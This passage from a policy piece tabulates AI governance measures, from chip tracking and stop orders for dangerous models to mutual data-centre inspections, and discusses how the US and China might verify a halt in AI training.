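| Chip tracking and location checks | much of the cluster registry | members of both parties who want to keep chips from China |
| Reports on sites and power use | a list of large sites | electricity customers and opponents of local data centres |
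| Power to stop one dangerous model | a tested stop order for one developer | sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act |
| Notice of large runs to a rival government | a list of the rival's runs to check | hardly anyone |
| Mutual inspection of data centres | proof that training has stopped | hardly anyone |

Chip tracking has the most momentum. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, according to Lau and colleagues. Much of that momentum comes from hostility to China. One bill under discussion, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Congress's likely first step could therefore give Beijing a reason to refuse later ones.

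Notices to a rival and mutual inspections have no such outside support, yet without them neither government could rely on the other's halt. American export officials would like to visit data centres abroad, but they have no reason to admit Chinese inspectors to American ones. The two governments could start smaller, with one reciprocal visit to a commercial data centre in each country to count chips and read the power meters. The visits would reveal little of military value, and two presidents who meet several times a year could arrange them without new legislation if the companies agreed.
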